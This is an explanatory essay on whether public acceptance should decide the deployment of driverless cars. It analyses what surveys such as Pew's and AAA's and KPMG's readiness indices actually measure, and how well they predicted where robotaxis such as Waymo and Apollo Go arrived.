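# Should public acceptance decide whether autonomous systems are deployed? What the research measures and what it can justify

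## What is public acceptance, and what would it mean to make deployment depend on it?

Public acceptance is a loose term that can mean people like a technology, say they would use it, do use it, or merely put up with it. Researchers began measuring it for self-driving cars long before most people could ride in one. Companies, consultancies and officials cite the results as signs that a country is or isn't ready for the cars, and people now cite similar polls in arguments about artificial intelligence in general.

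By one such measure, the American public is far from ready for driverless cars. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026), a US polling organisation, asked 5,119 adults, "How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car?" Seven per cent answered "extremely" or "very comfortable", according to Bishop's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026). Yet by the start of September, Waymo was giving members of the public driverless rides in 14 US cities, according to its *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026).

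The two figures do not conflict. Seven per cent of US adults is about 18 million people, far more than Waymo's cars could carry, and many of the people in Pew's sample live hundreds of miles from the nearest one. Pew also asked how people felt, and someone who is "not at all comfortable" with the thought of riding can still think that other people should be free to ride. Whether the 7% should have held up the service therefore depends on what counts as acceptance and what it would mean to make deployment conditional on it.

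### The vehicles and where they run

An automated vehicle (AV) is one whose software does all the driving, at least on some roads and in some conditions, with no human ready to take over. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and the acceptance literature focuses mostly on the upper levels. At Levels 2 and 3, a human still drives for part or all of the trip. A Level 4 vehicle drives itself on a limited set of roads, and a Level 5 vehicle could do so on any public road that a human can manage. Nordhoff, Kyriakidis and colleagues (2019), in *A multi-level model on automated vehicle acceptance (MAVA)*, reviewed 124 empirical studies and limited their model to Levels 4 and 5, because the lower levels raise other problems, such as how a driver takes back control.

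The level of automation alone does not show what people were reacting to. Zoellick, Kuhlmey and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing acceptance of electric automated vehicles*, questioned people who had just ridden in highly automated shuttles on two hospital campuses in Berlin. The shuttles never went faster than 12 km/h, and each was attended by an operator with a remote control. A robotaxi is a car that the public can hail for a paid ride, and it drives in ordinary city traffic with nobody at the wheel. Both are highly automated vehicles, but a favourable answer about one is weak evidence that people would accept the other.

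Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs robotaxis that keep to fixed service areas, which makes them Level 4. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026) notes that the service covers only part of each of its 14 cities. "Open to the public" has also meant different things in different places. In Denver, San Diego and Tampa, tens of thousands of people had signed up in advance, and Waymo admitted them gradually. Dallas went through the same stage earlier. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports nearly 150,000 riders there from an interest list between February and August, when the company let anyone with the app hail a car. San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa reached that point on 14 October. The service became available in Las Vegas on 14 September, starting around the city's main strip, according to Chen's *Waymo's robotaxis are now available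 in Las Vegas* (2026). In late October Waymo was still admitting riders there gradually, within 24 square miles.

### Six things that go by the name of acceptance

Writers on AVs use "acceptance" for at least six different things.

| Sense | What it amounts to | Who can have it |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude before use | A favourable or unfavourable view of AVs, from someone who has not ridden in one | Anyone |
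| Intention to use | A statement that one would ride | Possible riders |
| Actual use | Rides and fares | Riders |
| Support for permission | The view that the authorities should let the service run | Any resident or voter |
| Toleration | Putting up with the cars, without protest or obstruction | Bystanders: people exposed to the risk who did not choose to use the cars |
| Consent | Agreement to bear the risk, from someone who understands it and could refuse | Anyone exposed to the risk |

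A person's attitude toward driverless cars, intention to ride in them, actual use of them and support for allowing them can all differ. A nurse in San Diego, for example, might dislike the idea of driverless cars and tell a pollster in the spring that she would never ride in one. She might still ride in them regularly when her shift ends at two in the morning, because a car is four minutes away and the next bus is at five. She might also support allowing them elsewhere but sign a petition to keep them off the street where her daughter goes to school. Her neighbour might have no wish to ride in one but see no reason to stop anyone else.

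Pew's figures suggest that many people, like the nurse, ride without much enthusiasm. Only four in ten of those who had already ridden in a driverless car said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one. People's reasons for riding can also have little to do with the software. Julia Cardenas, who is blind and heads the San Diego chapter of the National Federation of the Blind, was among the supporters Waymo quoted at its September launch. Ordinary ride-hailing drivers may turn away her dog, and she welcomes a car with no driver to refuse her. Waymo chose whom to quote, so her case is no guide to how common this view is, but it does show how much a single "yes, I would use it" can leave out.

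Toleration and consent are the easiest pair to confuse. A cyclist who shares a lane with a robotaxi every morning and never complains is tolerating it. She may approve, but she may also not know whom to complain to, or not have noticed that the driver's seat is empty. To consent, she would need to know about the risk and have some real way to refuse it. A rider who hails the car comes much closer to consenting than the cyclist does, because the rider could have called an ordinary taxi.

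Zoellick and colleagues, themselves researchers in the field, object that studies define their central concepts differently or not at all, and then measure them with scales that can't be compared. They cite a review by Emeli Adell that found four categories of definition for acceptance alone, from attitudes such as satisfaction to actual use of the system, and 22 sub-groups of ways to measure it. Research on trust has the same problems. Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, calculated effect sizes for trust in machines without attempting to define it. One study of AVs borrowed its trust questions from research on online shopping.

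Even careful authors define acceptance differently. Adell defines it as the degree to which a person intends to use a system and, once it is available, to make it part of their driving. Zoellick and colleagues define it as a direct attitude towards the system, favourable or unfavourable, and measure intention to use separately, with its own questions. They warn that Adell's "acceptance" corresponds to their "intention to use". Treating both results as measures of the same thing would therefore confuse an intention with an attitude.

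Nordhoff and colleagues handle this variety by arranging it as a sequence. In their model, a person first encounters the idea of AVs through an advertisement, a friend's story or a test ride, then forms an attitude, decides whether to use the vehicles, and finally uses them or doesn't. They allow for people skipping stages or going through several at once, so the model can accommodate the nurse. It fits the cyclist less well because the sequence ends in use. It describes the decision of someone who might become a rider, not the position of someone who will only encounter the cars from outside.

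### What a gate is

Nordhoff and colleagues also call acceptance "a necessary condition" for AVs to improve road safety and cut congestion and pollution. This can be read as a causal claim that the vehicles can't do any good if nobody will ride in them. That is hard to dispute, though it concerns whether people use the vehicles rather than whether they like them, and the 14 cities are evidence that a service can start without most people being comfortable with it. The phrase can also be read as a rule that nobody may deploy the vehicles until the public accepts them. The causal claim doesn't support that rule. A company that misjudges demand loses money, which gives the company a reason to be careful but doesn't give a regulator a reason to forbid the attempt.

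The rule would make public acceptance a deployment gate, a condition that a system must meet before anyone may deploy or expand it. Other kinds of gates already exist. Aere (2026), in *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch in San Diego*, reported in August that the company had received the final approval to start service there, without which the service could not have opened. Companies also set their own gates. Waymo puts its system through a formal safety review before deployment on public roads, and judges readiness by "acceptance criteria". In safety engineering, these are the thresholds a system has to reach before the people responsible will sign it off, and they do not include public opinion. In Dallas, Waymo set a gate on expansion when it described driverless freeway testing as the last step before offering freeway routes to riders.

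Most uses of opinion research do not make deployment depend on public acceptance. A regulator who commissions a poll and reads it before deciding has taken advice, and can still approve deployment against the result. A company that surveys a city to decide how many cars to send there is doing market research. Waymo's sign-up lists look closest to that, because they show the company how much demand there is, and its September announcement gives no minimum number of sign-ups for opening service in a city. Monitoring after launch, through crash reports, complaints or repeat surveys, comes too late to be a condition of launching. It can become a condition of expansion if someone with the power to halt expansion decides in advance that a bad result will do so.

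Suppose a regulator decided that robotaxis may open only where the public accepts them. Nobody could apply the rule until the regulator specified what acceptance means, whose acceptance counts and how much is enough, and each of these choices can decide the outcome. If a majority of US adults must be at least somewhat comfortable with riding, robotaxis could open nowhere, because in the February survey the 7% and the further 16% who chose "somewhat comfortable" add up to only 23%. If enough local people must want to ride to keep the cars busy, Denver, San Diego and Tampa had probably passed the test before the first paid ride. A regulator might instead require majority support among residents, riders or not, for letting the service run at all. Neither the national comfort figure nor the sign-up lists could show whether that test was met, because neither the survey respondents nor the people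 who signed up were asked whether the service should be allowed.

A company whose vehicle failed a public acceptance test might find that advertising was the cheapest remedy, whereas a failed safety review would send its engineers back to the vehicle. The regulator would also have to ask the public before the cars arrived, when hardly anyone had encountered one. Even in February 2026, just 5% of US adults had ridden in a driverless car.

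Legitimacy is the reason anyone might still want such a gate. A decision is legitimate in the sociological sense when people regard it as rightful, and in the normative sense when it actually is rightful. It can be legitimate in one sense but not the other.

### Two tests for any measure

Before deployment could depend on a survey, an index or a trial ride, that instrument would have to measure what it is supposed to measure, which psychologists call construct validity. If someone uses it to forecast something, it also has to forecast that thing well, which is called predictive validity. An instrument can have one without the other. The written part of a driving test, for example, may be a good measure of whether a candidate knows the rules of the road but a poor predictor of whether the candidate will crash.

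The Berlin study illustrates how construct validity can fail in practice. Zoellick and colleagues gave 125 passengers a questionnaire meant to measure eight separate things, among them acceptance, trust, perceived safety and intention to use. They expected the answers to form nine groups, because the acceptance scale has two parts, usefulness and satisfaction. Answers within nearly every scale were consistent enough. But when the researchers ran a factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers rise and fall together, the groups did not match the ones they had planned. That leaves open the possibility that a score labelled "acceptance" partly measures trust, feeling safe, or enjoyment of a novelty. The sample was small, and a larger one might have given a cleaner pattern. The researchers themselves doubted whether some of the scales were suitable.

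Predictive validity is harder to check because the predicted behavior has to happen first, and for years it had not. The surveys that Zoellick and colleagues reviewed covered vehicles that respondents could not buy or ride in. In one, respondents said they would pay an average of US$5,857 to add Level 4 automation to a car. That does not show whether they would pay it once a dealer offered the system, and the researchers who ran the survey expected views to change as the public gained experience.

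What counts as a good forecast depends on its use. A transit agency might want to know how many rides people will take, and a mayor how many people will protest, and the same poll could be useful to one and useless to the other. If officials instead treat a poll as a kind of vote, a way to respect what residents want, it doesn't need to predict ridership. Its value then depends on whether it asked the right question and whether the right people got to answer. But when a government or an investor uses a ranking of countries' readiness for driverless cars to judge where the cars will come first, the ranking can now be checked against where they have come.

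## What do readiness indices measure, and did they foresee where driverless cars arrived?

A readiness index is a composite score built from many measures to show how prepared countries or consumers are for a technology. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG published three that ranked countries on autonomous vehicles, mainly for public bodies responsible for transport and roads. Its *Autonomous Vehicles Readiness Index* (2018) put the Netherlands first of 20 countries, Singapore second, the United States third and China 16th. The *2019 Autonomous Vehicles Readiness Index* (2019) covered 25 countries and kept the Netherlands first. Singapore overtook the Netherlands in the *2020 Autonomous Vehicles Readiness Index* (2020), which covered 30 countries.

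### From raw figures to a rank

KPMG sorts its measures into four groups, which it calls pillars.

| Pillar | Measures in 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and legislation | 7 | 7 | 7 | AV regulations, government-funded pilots |
| Technology and innovation | 9 | 7 | 9 | AV patents per head, market share of electric cars |
| Infrastructure | 6 | 6 | 6 | Road quality, 4G coverage, charging stations |
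| Consumer acceptance | 4 | 5 | 6 | People living in test areas, use of technology |
| Total | 26 | 25 | 28 | |

In 2018 KPMG and its research partner Roubini ThoughtLab scored six of the 26 measures after reading press coverage and government documents. They took the rest from existing research by KPMG and by bodies such as the World Economic Forum and the World Bank. A country could earn up to seven marks for its AV regulations, and it earned more by placing few restrictions on when, where and how companies tested their vehicles. A government that made companies meet demanding requirements before testing would therefore lose marks.

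The raw figures come in different units, so KPMG rescales each of them to run from 0 to 1:

*rescaled value = (country's figure − lowest figure) ÷ (highest figure − lowest figure)*

On every measure the best-placed country gets 1 and the worst-placed gets 0. KPMG then averages the rescaled values within each pillar and gives every pillar the same maximum, which works out from the published scores at nine points:

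*pillar score = 9 × (sum of rescaled values ÷ number of measures)*

The total is the sum of the four pillar scores, so a perfect country would get 36.

Singapore's consumer-acceptance score for 2018 was based on four measures. Everyone in Singapore lived in a test area, so it scored 1 for the share of people living in one. Its figure for public acceptance of AVs was 0.62, and countries ranged from 0.28 (Spain) to 0.95 (Brazil), so it scored (0.62 − 0.28) ÷ (0.95 − 0.28), or 0.51. The same calculation gives 0.52 for use of technology and 0.92 for the World Economic Forum's rating of technological readiness. The four scores average 0.736, and multiplying by nine gives 6.63, the highest score on the pillar.

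Under this method, a country's score depends on which other countries are in the list, because the highest and lowest figures set the scale. KPMG reported in 2020 that 17 of the 25 countries from the year before had raised their scores, but it had also added five countries and changed some of the measures. The pillars have equal weight, so a measure counts for less when its pillar contains more of them. In 2018 a single consumer-acceptance measure made up one-sixteenth of the total, while a single measure in the larger technology pillar made up one thirty-sixth.

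### How far the order depends on the weights

Each pillar counts for a quarter of the total, but a reasonable person could weight them differently. Someone who thinks a country can't have driverless cars without companies able to build them might count technology twice. The published 2018 scores show how that would affect the top four.

| Country | Policy | Technology | Infrastructure | Consumer acceptance | KPMG's total | Total with technology counted twice |
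|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 7.89 | 5.46 | 7.89 | 6.49 | 27.73 | 33.19 |
| Singapore | 8.49 | 4.26 | 6.72 | 6.63 | 26.08 | 30.34 |
| United States | 6.38 | 6.97 | 5.84 | 5.56 | 24.75 | 31.72 |
| Sweden | 6.83 | 6.44 | 6.04 | 5.41 | 24.73 | 31.17 |

Singapore drops from second to fourth, and the United States and Sweden each move up a place. If technology counts three times, the United States also passes the Netherlands, 38.69 to 38.65.

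The choice of measures matters as much, and it put the Netherlands first in KPMG's first index. KPMG included two measures of electric cars because it expected most AVs to be electric, though neither has much to do with whether a car can drive itself. The Netherlands had about 19 charging stations for every 100 kilometres of paved road, while no other country had more than 3.5, so after rescaling it scored 1 and the runner-up, China, scored 0.18. The Netherlands also had the highest market share of electric cars. Together the two measures gave it 2.5 points and Singapore less than 0.2, and it beat Singapore by 1.65 points overall. Without them, and with the remaining measures averaged in the same way, Singapore would have come first, by about 27.8 to 27.1.

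China's case is different, because no choice of pillar weights could have placed it higher than 13th in 2018. Twelve countries beat it on all four pillars. Its low score came from the measures themselves. KPMG divided patents, company headquarters and investments by national population, which favours small rich countries. In 2019 it counted 3,548 AV patents and applications from China, the third-highest number after Japan and the United States, but China scored only 0.06 out of 1 on the per-head measure. KPMG also measured the share of the population living in test areas. In 2018 China's share was 0.9%, or about 12 million people, roughly twice the population of Singapore, which got full marks.

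### What KPMG counted as consumer acceptance

Most of the consumer-acceptance pillar consists of proxies, which measure things KPMG expected to go along with acceptance. Only one measure came from asking people about AVs, and it appeared in two editions.

| Measure | Kind | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey data on attitudes to AVs | Opinion | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Share of people living in or near test areas | Proxy | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
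| Use of technology by people and civil society | Proxy | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| World Economic Forum technology readiness | Proxy | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Share of people who have used ride-hailing | Proxy | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Phone, broadband and internet adoption | Proxy | | | ✓ |
| Digital skills, as business executives rate them | Proxy | | | ✓ |
| Individual readiness (internet use, literacy, education) | Proxy | | | ✓ |

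Public opinion of AVs accounted for about 6% of the total score in 2018, 5% in 2019 and nothing in 2020, though the pillar kept the same name.

Some of the proxies are easier to defend than others. KPMG reasoned that people who see AVs on the road will be more comfortable using them, but this would have to be tested. The number of people who have used ride-hailing at least records behaviour close to hailing a robotaxi. Literacy and broadband subscriptions show that a country is rich and connected, but its people may still dislike the idea of driverless cars.

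The opinion data were weak in both editions that had them. For 2018 KPMG assembled figures from a 2015 survey of ten countries, research from 2013 for three more, and separate national studies in Australia and Spain. Where it had no survey, it used the figure for a comparable country or a global average. Austria and Germany have the same value, as do New Zealand and Australia. For 2019 the firm commissioned its own survey, which put one question to 100 people from online panels in each country: "What is your general opinion of autonomous vehicles?" With a random sample of that size, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. KPMG's summary describes the survey as a test of people's willingness to ride in an AV, although the firm had asked only for their general opinion.

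Even so, KPMG reported "a striking correlation" in the 2019 survey: the less prepared a country was, the more positive its people's opinion of AVs. India and Mexico, 24th and 23rd of the 25 countries overall, had the most favourable opinions, and Britain and the United States had the least favourable. Across all 25 countries, the correlation between the opinion measure and the total score is about −0.63, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The 2018 data showed a similar pattern, with people in Brazil, India and China the most accepting. KPMG suggested that people with poor road transport have more to gain from AVs than people whose roads and buses already work well.

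This makes it hard to say what the pillar score means. Adding measures together makes sense if they all reflect the same underlying thing, because errors in one then tend to cancel errors in another. Adding measures that run in opposite directions cancels information. In 2019 the United Arab Emirates scored 2.98 out of 5 on consumer acceptance before the final scaling, and the United Kingdom scored 2.87. The Emirates had one of the highest values for opinion, 0.97, while the United Kingdom had 0, which means that Britons were the least favourable of the 25 populations, not that no Briton liked driverless cars. The totals were close because Britain scored higher on technology use and ride-hailing. An official who saw only the pillar scores would think that the two publics felt much the same.

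India is the extreme case. It had the best opinion score of any country but 0 on each of the other four measures, so it came last for consumer acceptance, while the United Kingdom came tenth with the worst opinion score. The Indian government had effectively banned the vehicles despite favourable public opinion. KPMG quoted a minister who said in July 2017 that he would not allow driverless cars because they would take people's jobs. The index can't be used to determine whether public acceptance should have changed his mind.

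### Where the cars arrived

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020, a few months after the last edition of the index. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, began charging for driverless rides in Wuhan and Chongqing in 2022. In November 2025, the trade news site Gasgoo carried Baidu's announcement that it was expanding a fully driverless fleet in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates. *Uber launches Baidu's fully driverless Apollo Go in Dubai* (Leggett, 2026) reported that riders there could hail the cars through Uber from August 2026. In the United States, Hyundai's subsidiary Motional also began paid driverless rides, in Las Vegas in December 2026 with a handful of cars, according to *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless* (Dnistran).

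| Country | 2018 rank (of 20) | 2019 rank (of 25) | 2020 rank (of 30) | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | 4 | 4 | Public driverless rides since 2020; Waymo in 14 cities by September 2026 |
| China | 16 | 20 | 20 | Paid driverless rides since 2022 |
| United Arab Emirates | 8 | 9 | 8 | Driverless cars in Abu Dhabi and Dubai |
| United Kingdom | 5 | 7 | 9 | Apollo Go tests in London with safety staff on board |

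The index was roughly right about the United States and badly wrong about China. In 2018 it ranked Britain fifth and China 16th, yet the Chinese company Baidu began road tests in London in July 2026, according to TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026). Its partner there is FreeNow, a taxi platform owned by the US ride-hailing company Lyft. EconoTimes' *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London* (2026) puts public rides in the city in 2027 at the earliest, if regulators approve.

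KPMG's readiness index ranked the Netherlands first in 2018 and 2019 and second in 2020. But in the 2020 edition Stijn de Groen, who led the firm's mobility work there, said that the time needed to solve "edge cases", the rare situations that software handles badly, would probably hold back self-driving on Dutch public roads. The same pages describe a failed attempt by the Dutch government to test an AV and award it a driving licence.

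KPMG can fairly say that it claimed to measure preparedness and did not promise a forecast. Companies look for large markets, so a small country with excellent roads and sensible laws may still have to wait for driverless cars. The 2018 edition came closer to a forecast when it suggested that the four countries at the bottom of the table, which were India, Mexico, Russia and Brazil and did not include China, might be slower to adopt AVs.

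KPMG's index covered driverless buses and trucks as well as robotaxis. By 2020 Norway, in third place, had three driverless bus routes in Oslo, although the speed limit for such vehicles had only just gone up from 16 to 20 km/h. Singapore's plans gave priority to public transport and freight over private cars. The index might look more accurate if it were judged by driverless buses. Four countries, picked because reports document their services, are also not enough to calculate a success rate for a table of 20 or 30. That would require knowing, for every country on the list, when paid driverless service began or that it hadn't begun.

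The comparison does show that driverless cars could arrive in a country without a high score. China had a robotaxi service within two years of being ranked 20th of 30. A government or investor who used the ranking to predict where robotaxis would come first would have picked the wrong countries.

Part of the problem is that KPMG ranked countries, while robotaxis arrive in cities. *Are robotaxis finally here?* (Domonoske and Schmitz, 2026) reported in August that the cars had arrived, but only in some cities. Someone deciding whether to launch in Phoenix has little use for the average quality of American roads. In 2020 KPMG also profiled five cities, including Beijing, but it still ranked by country.

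One measure matches the later arrival of driverless taxis much better. In 2019 China ranked first and the United States second for the share of people who had used ride-hailing, and these were the first two of the four countries to get driverless taxis. But the Emirates ranked 22nd of 25 on the same measure and got the cars before Britain, which ranked third. With 25 measures to choose from, one is also likely to match a handful of events by chance. The match is therefore weak evidence that an index should count what people do and ignore what they say.

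### Indices of AI readiness, and an index of answers

Indices of readiness for AI in general are built much like KPMG's. The International Monetary Fund's 2024 AI Preparedness Index, which covers more than 170 economies, combines four parts: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour-market policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. It has no component for public opinion of AI, so a country could rank near the top even if most of its people opposed it. That design is defensible for economists who want to know which workforces could adapt, but a high rank is not evidence that a population has accepted AI.

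J.D. Power, a US consumer-research firm, built its Mobility Confidence Index entirely from people's answers. The index scores the American public's readiness for fully automated vehicles out of 100. *Consumer Confidence in Fully Automated Self-Driving Vehicles Continues to Decline* (ITS Digest, 2023) reports that the firm surveyed 3,000 vehicle owners online in July 2023 and balanced the sample to match basic census figures. The score covers six topics: personal vehicles, commercial vehicles, public transit, riding if age or injury prevented the respondent from driving, sharing the road with automated vehicles, and intention to buy one. The 2023 score was 37, down from 39 in 2022 and 42 in 2021.

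This index is closer to what most people would understand by public acceptance, and unlike KPMG's, it doesn't treat broadband as evidence of enthusiasm. But it combines answers about different things, such as comfort with sharing the road, which is close to toleration, and intention to buy, which is a customer's plan. A two-point fall doesn't show which of the six topics caused it. The sample also excludes people who don't own a vehicle, some of whom have the strongest reasons to use a robotaxi.

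J.D. Power's score predicted where service would arrive no better than KPMG's ranking did. It was low and falling in 2023, yet Waymo's service had reached 14 cities three years later. As with Pew's comfort figure, the two facts don't conflict. The score was 67 among people who had ridden in a robotaxi in Phoenix or San Francisco, which J.D. Power took as a sign that experience builds confidence. But people who were already confident may have been more likely to ride.

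In the same wave, J.D. Power asked for examples of fully automated personal vehicles that people could buy or lease, and 22% answered "Tesla" or "Autopilot", the name of Tesla's driver-assistance system. A driver had to supervise that system at all times, so some of the confidence and distrust in the index may have been about a car that could not drive itself.

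## What do acceptance surveys measure?

J.D. Power combined answers on six topics into one score. Most pollsters publish each question separately, which shows how much a result depends on what they asked. Recent surveys in the United States and Britain have asked whether people would trust a self-driving car, feel comfortable or safe in it, be afraid to ride in it, want to try it, or let a self-driving service operate at all.

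### One public, several questions

AAA, an American motoring organisation, has surveyed people about self-driving vehicles every year since 2016. My Central Oregon's *AAA* reported how its 2025 respondents divided between fear and trust, and Kelley Blue Book gave the sample size, 888 adults. Pew asked about comfort in one of two large surveys in early 2026. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* describes the other, the Transportation Heartbeat of America. Marist Poll's *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025* (2025) named Waymo in its question. The polling firm YouGov (2026) asked 5,168 British adults about riding in self-driving vehicles, and its *Driverless Cars* (2025) covers 16 questions that it asked the same 1,164 Americans within five days.

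| Survey | What it asked about | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA, January 2025 | Trust or fear of riding | 888 | 13% trust, 61% afraid, 26% unsure |
| Marist, July 2025 | Likelihood of trying a taxi service such as Waymo | 1,542 | 56% unlikely |
| YouGov, September 2025 | Wanting to ride, given the chance | 1,164 | 32% yes, 60% no |
| The same | Feeling safe as a passenger | 1,164 | 25% safe, 64% unsafe |
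| The same | Allowing driverless taxis in one's own city | 1,164 | 24% support, 58% oppose |
| YouGov, January 2026 (Britain) | Willingness to ride, if the law allowed the cars | 5,168 | 23% willing, 68% unwilling |
| Pew, February 2026 | Comfort riding | 5,119 | 23% at least somewhat comfortable, 71% not |
| Heartbeat, February–March 2026 | Comfort riding alone | 8,567 | 25% somewhat or very comfortable |

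In four surveys across two countries, about a quarter of people say they would feel comfortable, safe or willing. AAA's figure is only 13%, but its respondents could also say they were unsure, and a quarter of them did. That option lowered both the favourable share and the share who said they were afraid, which was ten points below the share Pew found uncomfortable. AAA's respondents therefore look more hostile than Pew's when the favourable answers are compared, but less hostile when the unfavourable ones are.

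The cut-off for counting someone as comfortable matters as much as the choice of word. Bishop highlights the 7% who would be "extremely" or "very" comfortable, while Batur and Pendyala also count people who are "somewhat comfortable". A city councillor shown 7% for February and 25% for March would think comfort had more than tripled in a month. When both figures include "somewhat comfortable", they differ by less than two percentage points.

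YouGov's American survey allows a cleaner comparison because every question went to the same sample in the same week. Only 7% thought a driverless car was currently safer to ride in than a car driven by an average person, yet 32% wanted to ride in one or already had. As attractions of a driverless taxi, 46% picked not having to tip and 43% picked its availability at all hours.

The same survey asked whether driverless taxis should be allowed in the respondent's city, which is the question closest to a regulator's decision. Only 24% supported allowing them, fewer than were willing to ride in one. Opposition was about as common as refusal to ride, and 19% weren't sure. The totals don't show whether the same people gave both unfavourable answers. But 60% named job losses for human drivers as a disadvantage, which gives even someone who would enjoy the ride a reason to oppose the service.

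In Britain the spread is wider. Tennant, Stares and colleagues (2022), in *Driverless Futures?*, surveyed 4,860 people at the end of 2021 and set out to question them as citizens, whereas most surveys treat respondents as possible customers. They asked what first came to mind on hearing "self-driving vehicles", and classed 15% of the replies as positive. Then they gave a definition and asked whether the technology should be developed, and 52% said yes. Only 24% said they would be comfortable riding in such a vehicle. Across five such measures, 28% of respondents were always negative and 8% were always positive. Whether the other 64% counted as favourable, neutral or opposed depended at least partly on the question.

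### AAA's series as a gate

If a survey is to decide whether deployment is allowed, a long series with steady wording should work best, because officials could see when its results passed a set threshold. AAA's is the obvious candidate. Suppose a law had allowed driverless passenger services only while no more than 65% of drivers in AAA's latest wave were afraid to ride. The table covers nine waves, none from 2020 or 2021.

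| Wave | Afraid | Would trust | Service allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 75% | | No |
| Early 2017 | 78% | 19% | No |
| December 2017 | 63% | | Yes |
| Spring 2018 | 73% | | No |
| Early 2019 | Over 70% | | No |
| 2022 | 55% | 15% | Yes |
| 2023 | 68% | | No |
| 2024 | 66% | 9% | No |
| 2025 | 61% | 13% | Yes |

The share of American drivers afraid of self-driving vehicles fell by 15 points during 2017. In January 2018, *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don't Trust Self-Driving Cars* (Korosec, 2018) reported AAA's finding that 20 million more drivers than a year earlier would trust a self-driving vehicle to take them for a ride. Two months later, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Trust then fell (Korosec, 2018, *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*), and the share who were afraid rose to 73% (Insurance Journal, 2018, *American Drivers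 Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles*). A year later it was still above 70% (Automotive Fleet, 2019, *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles*). AAA attributed the lasting fear partly to well-publicised incidents and partly to the unknown (Insurance Journal, 2019).

The timing fits AAA's explanation, and a ten-point rise is more than chance would usually produce between two samples of about a thousand. But it is smaller than the fall during 2017 and the 13-point rise from 2022 to 2023 reported in Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*. Because the series swings this much anyway, it can't show how much of any one change a particular crash caused.

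If the series had been used as a gate, companies would have received permission in December 2017, three months before the Uber crash and nearly three years before Waymo opened its driverless service to the public. Every company would then have lost permission because of Uber's crash. Waymo would have had to stop in Phoenix and San Francisco in 2023 and 2024, regardless of its cars' record there. A limit of 70% would have let the service run through both years, while a limit of 50% would have kept every company from starting and a limit of 80% would never have required one to stop.

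A supporter of such a gate could reply that officials should average several survey waves so that one bad year doesn't close a service. The average for 2023 to 2025 is exactly 65%, so permission would have depended on whether the law said "no more than" or "less than".

The trend also depends on which answer is tracked. In AAA's surveys between early 2017 and 2025, the share who were afraid fell by 17 points, which looks like growing acceptance, but the share who would trust the vehicle also fell, from 19% to 13%. Both could fall because the share who were unsure rose from 4% (Automotive Fleet, *Americans Remain Wary of Self-Driving Cars*, 2017) to 26%. Over the same period, AAA switched from random telephone calls to a standing panel. If most panel members answered on a screen that listed "unsure" as a choice, the switch may explain some of the change.

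A separate survey by AAA's research arm points the same way as the trust column. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that comfort with robotaxis and privately owned driverless cars declined over those years, while comfort with fully automated trains and subways grew. The survey covers only licensed drivers with at least some familiarity with vehicle automation. An official asking whether Americans had become more accepting since 2019 could find support for either answer in AAA's own publications.

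### Noise, mismatched pictures and opinions formed on the spot

Sampling noise, the chance difference between a random sample and the population, is the easiest error to calculate. AAA's 2025 wave had a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points. The difference between two waves of that size has a margin of about six points, because each wave has its own error. F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) reported that nervousness about riding had fallen from 66% to 61% in a year. Chance could produce a five-point fall, but this one would have reopened the service under the 65% rule.

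Chance doesn't explain every disagreement between surveys. Whether someone has ridden in a driverless car is a matter of fact, so surveys should agree on it more closely than on feelings. Within weeks of each other, Pew found that 5% of US adults had ridden in one and the Heartbeat survey found 7%. With samples this large, chance would usually move Pew's figure by only about 0.6 points either way and Heartbeat's by about 0.5, or slightly more once weighting is included. Rounding may exaggerate the gap, but chance alone is unlikely to have produced it.

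Other surveys disagree by more. In YouGov's September 2025 survey, 3% said they had already ridden in a driverless car. James's *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* reports that a Gallup poll found 10% in October. That is the difference between about 8 million riders and about 26 million. Even in Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, a University of Southern California survey of 1,280 residents between February and May 2026 found that only 5% had recently used an autonomous ride-hailing service (*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars*, 2026). It would be odd if 10% of the whole country had ridden in a driverless car when most of it had no such service. The Los Angeles question was narrower, since it left out older rides and other kinds of vehicle. Even so, some respondents in the national surveys were probably counting something else, such as an airport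 shuttle or a friend's Tesla.

Survey respondents who disagree about what kind of vehicle they have ridden in are likely to picture different vehicles when asked how they would feel about riding in an autonomous one. In AAA's 2023 survey, 22% of Americans expected driver-support systems with names like Autopilot to drive the car without supervision. The regional club AAA Oregon/Idaho said the 2025 results showed fear of a vehicle "without the traditional pedals and steering wheel", although the Waymo cars then carrying passengers had both. Pollsters add to the confusion by using different names for the technology. *Public discomfort at the prospect of autonomous vehicles* (Tennant, Stares and Howard, 2019) reviewed 58 surveys. Some asked about cars and others about vehicles, which they called autonomous, automated, driverless or self-driving.

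People can understand automation better without trusting it more. Pavlov reports in *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* that 58% of Americans in J.D. Power's 2026 survey correctly defined full automation, up from 43% two years earlier, but the confidence index hadn't moved. If misunderstanding were the main cause of distrust, confidence should have risen.

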